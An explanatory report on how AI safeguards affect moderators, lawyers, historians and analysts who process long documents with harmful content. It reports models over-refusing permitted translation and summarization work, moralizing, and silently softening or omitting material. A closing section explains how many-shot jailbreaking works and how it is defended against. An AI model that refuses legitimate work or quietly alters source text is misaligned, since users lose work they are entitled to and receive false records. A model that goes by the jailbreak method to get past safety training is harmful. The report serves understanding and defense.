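# Using AI models on long documents that contain disturbing or dangerous material

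## The users, the documents and the safeguards between them

Some jobs consist largely of reading violent, hateful or dangerous text. Content moderators, lawyers, historians of extremism and computer security analysts all do such work, and they usually have more pages than they can get through. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can sort, translate and summarize those pages quickly, which spares people some of the exposure. The companies that supply the models build safeguards against misuse, but these react mainly to the text, so they may treat a historian who uploads a pamphlet calling for murder the same way as a sympathizer who uploads it.

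A moderator at a social media company might have several thousand reported posts in a dozen languages and need to decide which ones break the rules on threats and hate speech. A lawyer in a harassment suit receives years of emails and chat logs and needs to find the relevant messages, which are often the ugliest. A historian has scanned an archive of extremist pamphlets and wants translations and a summary of how the movement's targets changed. A security analyst has a folder of malware reports, many with fragments of hostile code, and wants to know which reports describe the same attacker.

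All four supply the text themselves and ask the model to translate, summarize or classify it, which makes the work a transformation task. The analyst's work is also dual-use, because an explanation of how malware works helps defenders but could also help attackers. Even the moderator's simple job can go wrong. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) describes a system that translated posts into English before a classifier checked them for toxicity. The translating model sometimes declined to translate toxic posts, so those posts never reached the classifier.

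### Tokens, context windows and whole files

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take in at once. It has to hold the user's documents, the earlier conversation and the answer, according to *Context windows*, a manual page from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Current Claude models have a window of one million tokens. Some older ones have 200,000, which is about 500 pages according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* The historian with scans faces a tighter limit, since one request can include at most 600 images or PDF pages.

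In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) worked with interviews with 21 Black men who had survived shootings and other community firearm violence. The interviews averaged about 11,500 words each, or about 240,000 in total. According to AI Toolbox, a third-party guide, a million tokens is roughly 555,000 words on the newer Claude models, so the whole collection would fit into a single request.

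People want that because the meaning of a document often depends on another one. A threat in a March email may use a nickname coined in January. A security customer quoted in Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* wanted to keep "every entity, signal, and working theory in view" during an investigation, though this is a testimonial the vendor picked.

Whether whole files give better results is less clear. Zhu and colleagues asked a very small open-weight model (one with public parameters, which users can run on their own machines) to list the themes in each interview, and compared its lists with human researchers' lists. The model finished in about ten minutes when given whole interviews, and a larger share of its themes were relevant. It took more than seven hours on average when given short question-and-answer excerpts, but found many more of the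 researchers' themes. Larger models may do better with whole files, though Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the context window fills. Attackers have also used very long inputs to override models' safety training, and defenses against these attacks can affect legitimate long files.

### One pamphlet, five layers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud company, sells access to models from many developers through its Bedrock service. Its guide for public-sector customers, *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, attributes refusals to three layers: the safety training each developer gives its model, each developer's usage policy, and the abuse detection that AWS runs across the platform. AWS acknowledges that these mechanisms cannot distinguish malicious intent from legitimate need, and it lists moderation platforms and law enforcement analysts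 among the customers who may encounter them. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, adds filters on both the model's input and its output.

Suppose the historian submits a pamphlet that urges attacks on a minority and praises earlier ones. Before any software processes it, the developer's usage policy applies. This policy is a contract, and the cloud platform may add its own. The AWS policy, for example, forbids customers to use its AI services to harass people or encourage harm to them. Translating an old pamphlet for research does neither. Users in law enforcement or surveillance have more to check, because AWS notes that some developers restrict such work, either absolutely or with possible exceptions. Users see no sign that a policy applies unless another layer enforces it or the provider closes their account.

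The input filter then checks the pamphlet. This content filter is a classifier, separate from the model, that can block text. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* lists four main categories of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), each with four levels of severity, and places terrorism and violent extremism under violence. If the pamphlet scores above the threshold, the historian's software receives an HTTP 400 error and the model never receives the text. Microsoft builds the filter, and customers can adjust the thresholds but need Microsoft's approval to go beyond the standard settings.

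Filters of this kind can be broad. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, ran 3,121 Wikipedia pages through the moderation filter that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offers to developers. Violence accounted for 81.5% of what it flagged, and the flagged material included an account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. It can also be hard to find what caused a block. Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, described a prompt that the filter blocked even though Bell's company had set the filter to block only high-risk text. The company read the prompt, found nothing that seemed high-risk and redacted everything remotely arguable, but the filter blocked it again. This is one customer's account, but Microsoft's own sample error contains only a general message and a code,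 and doesn't identify a passage. A user with a 500-page file may have to split it up and resend the pieces to find the page responsible.

Developers run filters as well. Anthropic attaches safety classifiers to its Fable models, the most capable it offers to the general public. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that these classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so one page in the analyst's folder can stop a harmless question about the rest. Anthropic has said that it deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, as a safety margin, and it made that margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

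If the pamphlet gets through, the model may still refuse because of its safety training. The model's developer controls that training, and no filter setting on the cloud platform changes it. The user sees a refusal in ordinary prose, typically an apology and a statement that the model cannot help. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, another forum post, reported such replies to requests as harmless as booking medical appointments, after turning the violence and self-harm filters down to their lowest setting. The wording suggests that the model itself refused, since an input filter would have returned an error.

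A faithful translation repeats the pamphlet's content, so the output filter can block it even when the input filter has passed the original. Azure then gives "content_filter" as the reason the response ended. The user gets no text, or only the beginning if the service was streaming the answer.

Abuse monitoring can follow these steps. Microsoft looks for recurring signs of misuse across a customer's requests and may take a sample of inputs and outputs for review. AI models usually review the sample, and Microsoft staff do so when necessary. A historian who sends in three thousand pamphlets could well produce a pattern that looks like misuse. The cloud platform controls this monitoring, and the customer may not notice it until Microsoft limits or suspends the account.

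### Five ways the work can fail

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | A content filter stops the input or the output | The historian uploads a pamphlet and gets an error code |
| Refusal | The model itself declines the task | The lawyer asks for a summary of threatening emails and gets an apology |
| Partial refusal with moralizing | The model does part of the work and adds moral commentary | The moderator gets half the posts classified, then a paragraph on the harm of hate speech |
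| Silent omission | The output leaves out or softens material without notice | A call to kill becomes "strong criticism" in the translation |
| Rerouting | A weaker model answers in place of the one the user chose | The analyst picks Fable 5.2, and Opus 4.8 reads the malware report |

Providers do not use these words consistently. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, uses "refusal" for a stop by a safety classifier, which is a block in the sense above. Such a response arrives with HTTP code 200, which means success, and its content may be empty. A program that processes ten thousand files and checks only for error codes would count the blocked files as done.

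Open refusals can be rare when the material is mild. Dai and colleagues also asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat the Wikipedia pages word for word, and the systems they audited refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the time on average. The refusals were erratic. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025, refused the page on anti-abortion movements in 75 of 100 identical attempts. Almost 70% of its refusals cited the length of the text. Yet the audit, which retested the same pages every few weeks, recorded more than 380 instances in which the model repeated an article longer than one it refused citing length as one reason. The reason a model gives for refusing is therefore a poor guide to what the user should change.

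Those rates also leave out every response that fell short with no indication that it had. Some models agreed to repeat a page but stopped partway through. When given a text on Taiwan, DeepSeek's model produced a different text that called the island an inalienable part of China.

There is more evidence about how models moralize than about how often they do it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and found that most models justified their refusals on ethical grounds rather than by citing the provider's rules. Only 4% of all responses were partial compliance. These prompts were actually harmful, so a lawyer with a court file might see a different pattern. Models can also add commentary without refusing. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026), six models declined to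 discuss restricted books in only 0.07% of 40,800 tests, but their warnings and hedges varied with the type of book.

Rerouting mostly affects the analyst. When a classifier flags a Fable request as offensive cybersecurity, Anthropic's apps pass it to Opus 4.8, show a notice and label the answer with that model's name. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the same material can trigger the switch again if it is still there. Anthropic offers verified access for some defensive security work. Software developers have to set up rerouting themselves, and each response they receive includes the name of the model that wrote it.

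One of Fable 5's safeguards was invisible at first. WinBuzzer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had apologized for this safeguard, which targeted suspected attempts to train rival models on Fable's answers, and had promised to make it visible. Around that time, even professional testers could not readily tell which Claude model had answered them, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

### Why silent omissions escape notice

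When a safeguard blocks a document, it leaves a trace, such as an error code or an empty field, so the user knows which file to try again. If the model silently omits material instead, the text still reads fluently and nothing shows that anything is missing. Omissions are even harder to detect in summaries, because a summary leaves out most of its source anyway, and someone who has not read the source cannot tell whether the model was condensing the material or softening it.

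Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, measured how much a model can soften offensive text. They collected 23,347 sentences containing slurs and other sensitive expressions and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, paraphrase each one three times, with no instruction about tone. The model openly refused 232 of the 70,041 paraphrases, about one in 300. Language experts who did not know which sentences were originals then rated a sample on a four-step scale from polite to taboo. Derogatory sentences came back 0.87 steps milder on average, and taboo ones 1.7 steps milder. Some of this drop is noise, because ratings at the top of a scale can only fall, but the polite sentences, which could only rise, rose by just 0.16 steps. Counting only the refusals would have missed this softening. The model is old, and "paraphrase" invites more rewording than "translate"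 does, so the numbers probably do not carry over to current systems.

Models have been bad at comparing an output with its source, which weakens the obvious remedy of having a second model do it. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could spot what someone had removed from a text. They did poorly, but did much better when the researchers put a placeholder at each gap. A visible block works rather like a placeholder because it gives the checker something to find.

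Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in medicine. They took notes of medical consultations, deleted a known fact from some and added or altered a fact in others, and had AI checkers score each flawed note against its intact version. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing, eight checker designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones. Rewording the instructions did not make the detection of omissions good enough to use. Having the checker first list the facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note helped, but the better of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 6.2% of intact notes. Both methods failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note, and such restatements are likely to be common in long, repetitive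 documents.

The researchers made these deletions on purpose, and no safety training was involved, so the study is evidence about detecting omissions, not about how often models make them. People may be better at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians caught them about as often as other errors. But to check this way, the historian or the moderator would have to read the original, and the model was meant to save them most of that reading.

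## Processing harmful text versus producing it

Whether a refusal or an omission is an error depends on what the model should have done, and people disagree about that. A request for instructions on building a bomb is a harmful task because the request itself seeks something dangerous, whatever documents come with it. A request to translate an attached document into French is a harmless task, even if the document is a bomb-making manual. The moderator, the lawyer, the historian and the security analyst likewise give the model harmless tasks involving harmful material.

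OpenAI wants its models to carry out most harmless tasks, such as translation, on harmful text that a user supplies. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model should stop when it encounters the harmful material, as they believe a conscientious human translator would. They tested nine models against that standard and most did badly, though many of the same outputs would be correct by OpenAI's standard.

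### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who says that Boston is cold uses the word "Boston" to talk about a city, while someone who says that "Boston" has six letters mentions the word to talk about the word itself. The same distinction applies to whole sentences. A man who writes "I will burn your house down" to his neighbor uses the sentence to make a threat. A prosecutor who reads the letter aloud in court mentions the sentence without threatening anyone, and so does a translator who translates it for the prosecutor, even though the translation contains the whole threat.

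Quotation makes some harmful texts safer than others. A threat does harm because someone addresses it to a victim and seems to mean it, and quoting the threat removes most of that harm. Instructions for making an explosive are just as usable when quoted. Propaganda is somewhere in between. A historian who quotes a call to murder doesn't endorse it, but the quotation can still persuade a reader.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, applies the distinction. In one example, a user asks for a piece of propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, and for an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved answer quotes a 1930s leaflet, labels it as antisemitic propaganda and explains that the language is dehumanizing. The answer marked as a violation gives the same quotation with a date but no criticism.

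OpenAI similarly says that models should treat quoted text and file attachments as information and, by default, should not follow instructions in them. In another example, a comment submitted to a spam classifier includes a note telling language models that the comment is definitely not spam. The model should still classify it as spam. Likewise, if a pamphlet tells its readers to arm themselves, the model can treat that as information to report or translate.

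### OpenAI's rule for text the user supplies

OpenAI published the first Model Spec as a draft in May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists its rules, which included bans on information hazards (dangerous know-how) and content unsuitable for work. The draft also made a broad exception, under which a model should never refuse to transform content the user had supplied.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec kept the exception for transforming a user's text, but with a narrower scope. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, models may not produce sexual content involving minors even as a transformation, but may transform other classes of disallowed content. OpenAI added in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that the section on limits was meant to cover every reason it intends its models to have for refusing, so a refusal on any other ground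 is a mistake by OpenAI's own standard.

The text of October 2025 has the same structure.

| Class of content | What it includes | May the model write it? | May the model transform the user's copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | No | No |
| Restricted | Detailed dangerous instructions, private personal data | No | Yes, within limits |
| Sensitive | Erotica, gore, hateful or extremist material | Only in suitable contexts, such as education or history | Yes, within limits |

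A model should refuse a historian who asks for a drug recipe, because a scholarly purpose doesn't justify producing restricted content. If the historian pastes in an old recipe and asks for a translation, the model should normally translate it. The same applies to summarizing, paraphrasing, classifying, formatting or correcting the grammar of text the user supplies.

OpenAI reasons that transforming the text adds little risk because the user already has it. Ordinary software can translate or check spelling anyway. The company also points to legitimate uses, such as content moderation and annotation.

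The limits matter most for dangerous instructions. The model may only output material from the user's own input, so an archivist has to supply a pamphlet itself, not just its title or a link. If water has destroyed part of a seized manual, the model may translate what remains but should not guess at a missing quantity. It also should not clarify or correct instructions that someone intends to use for harm. This can conflict with the permission to fix grammar, since a garbled sentence may give the order of the steps. A user who reveals a criminal purpose can lose help that other users would get with the same text.

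OpenAI illustrates the rule with mild examples. One user wants to know how to ask in German whether weed is legal and where to get it. Another wants names, class years and phone numbers extracted from an alumni directory. Neither example helps much in deciding how to handle a 300-page manifesto. The rule covers "limited requests," but OpenAI doesn't specify how much text or how many files that allows.

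The ban on sexual content involving minors also affects people with good reasons to process it, such as child-abuse investigators and lawyers for survivors. OpenAI allows non-graphic discussion, including in accounts of personal harm, so its models may be able to summarize a survivor's statement without graphic detail, but they cannot faithfully translate a graphic statement.

OpenAI has since revised the document twice, in December 2025 and August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* list changes on topics such as teenage users and false premises, but none to the transformation rule. However, both revisions also included small edits that OpenAI did not itemize.

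A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of the company's current models, and acknowledges that training can lag behind the text or teach something unintended. The rule also covers only the model, so OpenAI's other safeguards may still block a translation that the Spec permits.

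### How nine models handled harmful source texts

Chu and colleagues cite the code of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters, which they say requires human translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest, the law or the profession. They want models to apply similar judgment to the text they process, and they call the failure to do so "in-content harm risk."

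To measure it, Chu and colleagues asked a model trained to comply with any request harmful questions in ten categories, including hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. They kept the 1,357 answers that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged, which were short, averaging about 311 tokens. They then paired each text with nine harmless tasks and gave every pair to nine models, collecting 12,213 responses from each. They used the same filter to identify harmful responses.

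| Main source of the content | Task | Share of harmful responses, average of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| The user's text | Translation | 51.2% |
| The user's text | Summarization | 40.0% |
| The user's text | Polishing | 31.9% |
| Both | Explanation | 35.2% |
| Both | Story writing | 32.5% |
| Both | Extension | 26.8% |
| The model's own knowledge | Dissemination | 14.5% |
| The model's own knowledge | Style writing | 9.5% |
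| The model's own knowledge | Topic writing | 7.1% |

Rates of harmful output differed widely between models. Llama 3, a small open-weight model from Meta, averaged 4% across the nine tasks. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, averaged 36%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 39%, and the Chinese open-weight model Qwen3 44%. On translation alone, Qwen3 reached 96%. Graphically violent texts led to harmful output in an average of 4.8 of the nine tasks, compared with 0.9 for hateful texts.

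A faithful translation of a violent text is also violent, so the filter is likely to flag it and the model then fails the test, even though a court translator who produced the same translation would have done the job properly. The percentages measure how often harmful content remained in the output. They are failure rates only if the reader accepts the researchers' view of what models should do.

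A model can also get a low score by translating badly. The researchers' annotators found responses in which a model declined to translate the original and offered a politer version. The versions they describe were still harmful, but one polite enough to pass the filter would count as safe, and a lawyer who relied on it would have a false account of the evidence. In a smaller experiment, two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo, produced fewer harmful translations when the hateful passage was in the middle of a longer text. Chu and colleagues checked the responses by hand and found that the models had silently skipped the passage rather than refused to translate it. Whatever the cause, such omissions improve the score.

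The averages across tasks are harder to interpret than the translation figure because they combine outputs that both sides would condemn with outputs that OpenAI wants. Translation and summarization clearly fall under OpenAI's exception, and so does polishing if it changes only grammar and wording. Topic writing falls outside the exception because it required models to write posts about a fictional ethnic group on the theme of the supplied text. Given a racist text, a compliant model would write new racist posts, which OpenAI also forbids.

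For tasks that depend on the user's text, the harmful content came almost entirely from that text. Chu and colleagues scored how much of it came from there on a scale from 1 to 5, and harmful translations, summaries and polished versions all averaged above 4.9. So the models seem to have mostly followed OpenAI's condition that they add no harmful material of their own.

This also affects the comparison between older and newer models. The researchers call GPT-5.2 less safe than GPT-4 Turbo, which averaged 22%. But GPT-4 Turbo predates the first Model Spec, and some of the increase may come from GPT-5.2 doing what OpenAI now asks. The experiment can't separate this effect from a real decline in safety.

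The evidence also has more ordinary limits. The filter agreed with human annotators on only about 80% of a sample of 600 responses. A model wrote the source texts, although the researchers found similar results when they compared 184 real posts from the forum 4chan with rewritten versions. None of the ten categories covers weapons, even though the researchers' leading example is a translation of instructions for a nuclear bomb, so the rates don't show how models handle a weapons manual.

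### Should a model stop when the material is harmful?

The argument for stopping can be set out in four premises:

1. A conscientious person doing a harmless job stops on discovering that the material is harmful.
2. A model that reflects human values should do the same.
3. Carrying on causes harm, because the output spreads the content.
4. Models can recognize harmful material, so they are able to stop.

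The comparison with translators doesn't support a general duty to stop. The code, as Chu and colleagues describe it, concerns harm to the public interest, the law or the profession. Translating a threat for a court serves the law, and courts expect interpreters to render obscenities and threats in full. Police forces and social media companies pay people to work through such material every day. A conscientious person in one of these jobs carries on because the client and the purpose justify the work.

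The researchers also cite the case of Tarek Mehanna, an American convicted of supporting Al Qaeda, partly for translating extremist books and videos into English. Mehanna translated them for a website, but a police translator could have produced the same English sentences without committing a crime. The case shows that translation can be part of a propaganda effort and so isn't always neutral, but it doesn't show that the text alone determines whether translating it is acceptable.

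A better defense of the analogy is that a human translator usually knows the client and can ask questions, while a model sees a text and perhaps an explanation, which the user may have invented. The difference is real, but OpenAI draws the opposite conclusion from it. Since the model often lacks the context to identify misuse, OpenAI has it assume good intentions in ambiguous cases and leaves misuse to monitoring and account penalties. Under this approach, the model shouldn't even ask about the user's purpose to decide whether to refuse.

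Much of the disagreement is therefore about which default does less damage when the model has no information about who is asking. That depends partly on how many of the people submitting these texts mean harm, and on how much the model's help is worth to them. Neither side provides numbers, and Chu and colleagues say they did not try to estimate how often such cases occur in real use.

The premise about spreading harm is stronger, because it exposes a gap in OpenAI's argument that the user already has the text. The user may not be able to read it, and may want to give it to others. Chu and colleagues use the example of an English text describing ways to bully people. A French version could enable bullying in French-speaking communities that the original would not have reached.

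Its point about ordinary translation software partly addresses them. If a free tool can produce an adequate French version, a model's refusal protects few people. This point is weaker when the model does much better than other tools, as it might with a rare language, or when the task is to turn 400 disorganized pages into a clear summary. OpenAI's ban on refining dangerous details offers some protection in the case of summaries, but the model still has to decide when a summary has become a refinement.

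Refusing can also harm people other than the user, as the lost posts in *Translate, then Detect* suggest. If nobody translates a threat, the people who could act on it may never learn of it.

There is some direct evidence that models can recognize harmful material. Chu and colleagues asked six models to translate 94 hateful texts, with and without an instruction to perform a safety check first. With the check, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful output fell from 100% to 28%, and the other five models' rates fell below 5%. The researchers conclude that the models can tell harmful content from harmless content but don't always apply that ability, which makes them "unwitting accomplices."

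The drop probably also occurs because an instruction to check for safety suggests that whoever wrote it wants unsafe texts turned down. A model that recognizes hatred in a pamphlet still doesn't know why the historian has it. For organizations that do this work, a general safety reminder in their standing instructions to the model could be causing refusals.

Chu and colleagues suspect that gaps in training explain much of what they found. They reviewed 500 samples from a large public dataset used to train models on human preferences, and none resembled a translation task with harmful content. One remedy they propose is having a model look up translators' codes of conduct before it translates. That could help, but the model would need to know which code applies, and a code for court interpreters could require it to leave nothing out.

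They acknowledge the danger of over-refusal, where a model might wrongly reject a text that merely explains a discriminatory term, and they say developers need to balance usefulness against harm. But they hold that the problem doesn't arise with their own dataset, because texts this severe should not appear even in an explanatory or educational context. This is the hardest part of their position to accept, because court files and archives contain targeted harassment and graphic descriptions of violence, and leaving that material out would falsify the record.

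The researchers also put four filters in front of the models. When a hateful text came alone, at most about 5% of the translations were harmful. When the same text came with ordinary news articles, three filters from Meta missed much more, while OpenAI's still kept the rate to about 5%. Screening the input in short pieces helped the weaker filters considerably, but it can also hinder legitimate users. Most of a lawyer's file may be routine email, and screening it piece by piece makes the filter more likely to find and block the one threatening message the lawyer was looking for.

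### A threat, a manual and a manifesto

OpenAI's rule permits a model to translate a threatening letter into English for a court, and the rule is right. The letter does its harm by frightening its target, and translating it for the judge doesn't repeat the threat or teach the user a dangerous skill. If models had to stop at harmful content, the model would refuse, and the court would have to find another translator. A softened translation would be worse than a refusal because the court might not notice the change, and the difference between "I will hurt you" and "you will regret this" could affect the verdict.

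A seized weapons manual is a harder case. Quoting the manual doesn't make it any less usable, and translating it may make it usable to people who couldn't read the original. OpenAI's exception appears to cover the manual, provided that the model adds and corrects nothing. But the concern about new readers is serious here, and the model can't verify that the user is a police officer.

The investigators may only want to know what kind of weapon the manual describes, or whether it matches another manual they hold, and a model could answer that without reproducing any of the steps. If they need the full text as evidence, it seems reasonable for a general-purpose service to require more than the user's word, at least where the instructions could lead to mass casualties. That check has to happen outside the conversation, through verified access or a model that the police run themselves, because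 an impostor can upload the same pages and give the same explanation as a real officer.

An extremist manifesto in an archive is dangerous because it can persuade readers. A historian needs an accurate translation, including the passages that made the text effective, because a milder version would make it hard to understand why anyone followed the movement. The same translation would suit a sympathizer who wants to publish it, and Mehanna's case shows that such people exist.

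Here the model has an option that the manual doesn't offer. It can translate the manifesto in full and add a note above the translation identifying the source as extremist propaganda, much as in OpenAI's example of the leaflet. The note leaves the historian's text intact. A sympathizer can delete it, so the case for translating still rests on the judgment that refusing would hinder researchers more than propagandists. That judgment is probably correct for a manifesto already in circulation, but less certain for an obscure text that has never appeared in the target language.

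### Why refusals are hard to loosen selectively

A developer who shares OpenAI's view might try to make a model less likely to refuse in general. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that the drawbacks of this approach outweigh the benefits. They count any refusal of a benign task as over-refusal, however harmful the content. For example, they record an error if a model declines to translate a question about making a poisonous gas at home, whereas Chu and colleagues would want the model to decline.

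Maskey and colleagues studied how a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, internally represents requests that it refuses. A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers, which researchers can search for patterns that accompany a refusal. When the model refused harmful requests, the pattern was much the same whatever the request, but the patterns for over-refusals varied by task. The model's representation of an over-refused translation was closer to that of a translation it had carried out than to that of a refused request for dangerous help.

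When the researchers then weakened the general refusal pattern, over-refusals fell from 55% to 25%, but refusals of harmful requests fell further, from 65% to 20%. An adjustment tailored to each task did better on both measures. It eliminated over-refusals in the test, but the model still refused only 30% of the harmful requests, less than half the original share.

The type of task had a large effect on how often the model refused. In a larger set of 3,725 prompts, Maskey and colleagues report over-refusal rates of 36.7% for translation, 27.7% for judging whether a text is positive or negative, 24.0% for picking out keywords, and 1.6% for labeling each word's part of speech. A historian who tests a model by asking for keywords could therefore misjudge how often it will refuse to translate.

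In this larger set, the researchers also separated tasks that return a bounded answer from tasks that generate new text, such as continuing a passage or drafting a message. They place translation in the first group, and consider refusal defensible in the second when the output could restate harmful content. This distinction is close to OpenAI's line between transforming and producing. Where to place translation is still a judgment call, because a translation can restate harmful content as fully as any draft.

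The results come from single runs on small models, and the difference between the two kinds of refusal was clear only in Llama. In that model, one pattern accounted for about 80% of the variation in warranted refusals across tasks and 47% of the variation in over-refusals. The corresponding gap was only 4 percentage points in a Qwen model and 6 in Google's Gemma. The largest commercial models may not work the same way. If they do, providers that want to serve historians and moderators would do better to train models on those users' tasks than to reduce refusals across the board. Modifying an open-weight model to refuse less may also make it more likely to help with requests that it should turn down.

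## How defenses against long-context attacks affect legitimate files

Many-shot jailbreaking is a long-context attack that fills the input with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. After enough examples, the model tends to comply with the attacker's own harmful request. Developers can shorten the context window, train models to resist the attack, alter the input, or place classifiers around the model. Any of these defenses could also affect someone with a genuine file of harmful text, but the published tests did not include such files. The likely effects can only be inferred from how each defense works and from tests on other material.

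### How an attack resembles a legitimate file

A moderator might send 500 abusive posts that colleagues have labeled and ask the model to label 500 more. A lawyer might send years of chat logs and ask for every message that contains a threat. Like a long-context attack, both inputs are long and repetitive and contain a lot of harmful text.

| | Attack | Moderator's labeled posts | Lawyer's chat logs |
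|---|---|---|---|
| Length and repetition | Long, same format throughout | Long, same format throughout | Long, fairly regular format |
| Harmful text | Throughout | Throughout | Scattered |
| Replies from an AI assistant | Invented, and always compliant | None | None, unless one party was a chatbot |
| Final request | Something harmful | Labels for more posts | A list of threatening messages |

The final request most clearly distinguishes these files from an attack, since the moderator and the lawyer both ask the model to transform the material they supply. A detector that screens a file piece by piece may not take that request into account. The assistant's replies within the file are a less reliable sign. If the lawyer is suing a company whose chatbot gave dangerous advice, the evidence consists of real conversations in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, so the file could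 look almost exactly like an attack except for the final request.

The moderator's labeled examples also rely on the ability that the attack exploits. Models can pick up a task from examples in the input, which researchers call in-context learning. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), found that the attack and ordinary in-context learning both follow a power law. For the attack, the average relationship is

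$$-\log P = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

where *P* is the probability of a harmful answer and *n* is the number of examples. *C* reflects how strongly the model resists at the start, *α* how quickly the examples wear that resistance down, and *K* the level at which the effect levels off. If the same mechanism is behind both, the researchers warn, it may be hard to block the attack without also making models worse at learning from examples.

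### Shorter context windows and extra training

A shorter context window would not have room for the many examples that many-shot jailbreaking needs. On Claude 2.0, a 2023 model, the attack failed with five examples and worked consistently with 256. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) calls limiting the length of the context window the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but the company wanted users to keep the benefits of long inputs.

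Limiting models to short context windows would seriously hinder these users. At the start of 2023, models could typically take in about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. Zhu and colleagues would have had to split a typical interview with a survivor of firearm violence into about six pieces to fit that limit. Developers have since moved to windows of a million tokens, so this defense is mostly of historical interest.

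Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, does not shorten the window. Anil and colleagues trained models to respond harmlessly to short versions of the attack. This raised *C* but left *α* almost unchanged, so the attack still worked once it was long enough. For example, if *α* were 0.5 and *K* were zero, doubling *C* would force an attacker to use four times as many examples. That is an obstacle in a small window, but much less of one in a window of a million tokens.

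Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, had more success with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. They trained it on about 4,000 examples, which mixed attacks in several formats with ordinary conversations. They then sent it the longest attacks that would reliably fit, and two other models judged its replies. Before training, the judges found as few as 3% of replies appropriate on one of the four test sets. After training, they found at least 96% appropriate on every set.

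The evidence on over-refusal is mixed. Ackerman and Panickssery tested their model on 200 harmless prompts that look harmful, and it refused fewer of them than before. But Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested a different fine-tuning method, MUSE, on the same Llama model, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 9% to 28% on one benchmark and from 8% to 17% on another. The effect on refusals therefore seems to depend on how developers train the model. All three benchmarks use short prompts, so they give little indication of how a model would respond to a file of 500 abusive posts.

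Fine-tuning could also make labeled examples less useful to the moderator. After Anil and colleagues fine-tuned their model, examples of good behavior no longer made good behavior more likely. This may only mean that the model had already learned what the examples would have taught it. Ackerman and Panickssery tested their fine-tuned model on an unrelated puzzle that a model can solve only by studying examples, and it did as well as the original. In long, ordinary conversations, however, the judges preferred the original model's replies in 52–59% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in 18–23%. The researchers attribute this mainly to style.

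### Adding warnings and removing speaker markers

In Anthropic's best-known result for a defense that changes the input, attack success fell from 61% to 2%. Anthropic described the approach as classifying and modifying the prompt before the model receives it. According to Anil and colleagues, the modification in this test added warnings before and after the prompt, telling the model to beware of jailbreaks, rather than rewriting the user's documents. They tested it on Claude 2.0 with 205 examples and requests from a single category, deception.

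A warning has the advantage over rewriting that it leaves the historian's pamphlet intact. It could still cause refusals, as the safety check in Chu and colleagues' experiment probably did, because it adds an instruction to be suspicious of a file that already looks suspicious. Anil and colleagues left studying the loss of usefulness for future work. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had put some defenses in place, but its announcement did not specify which, so a user whose file failed could not tell whether one of them was responsible.

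The position of the added text seems to matter a great deal. Anil and colleagues also tried putting examples of refusals before the prompt, but attack success fell only from 61% to 54%. Chen and colleagues put a single example of a refusal after the user's request, just before the model answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, this cut attack success from 63.5% to 4.2%, compared with 58.0% when the example was at the start of the input and 42.5% when it was in the middle. They found that as harmful examples accumulate, the model's internal representation of the final question drifts toward those of harmless questions, and they argue that a refusal at the end moves it back.

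This defense had little measured effect on harmless use. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by less than half a percentage point on both benchmarks for Llama. For a small Qwen model, they rose from 1.6% to 3.2% on one benchmark. Scores on two tests of long-document work fell by at most 0.7 points across four models. Those tests are the closest this research comes to legitimate long files, but they measure general ability and aren't built around abuse or violence. Over-refusal seems most likely when a file full of threats is followed immediately by an example of a refusal, but the researchers did not test that combination.

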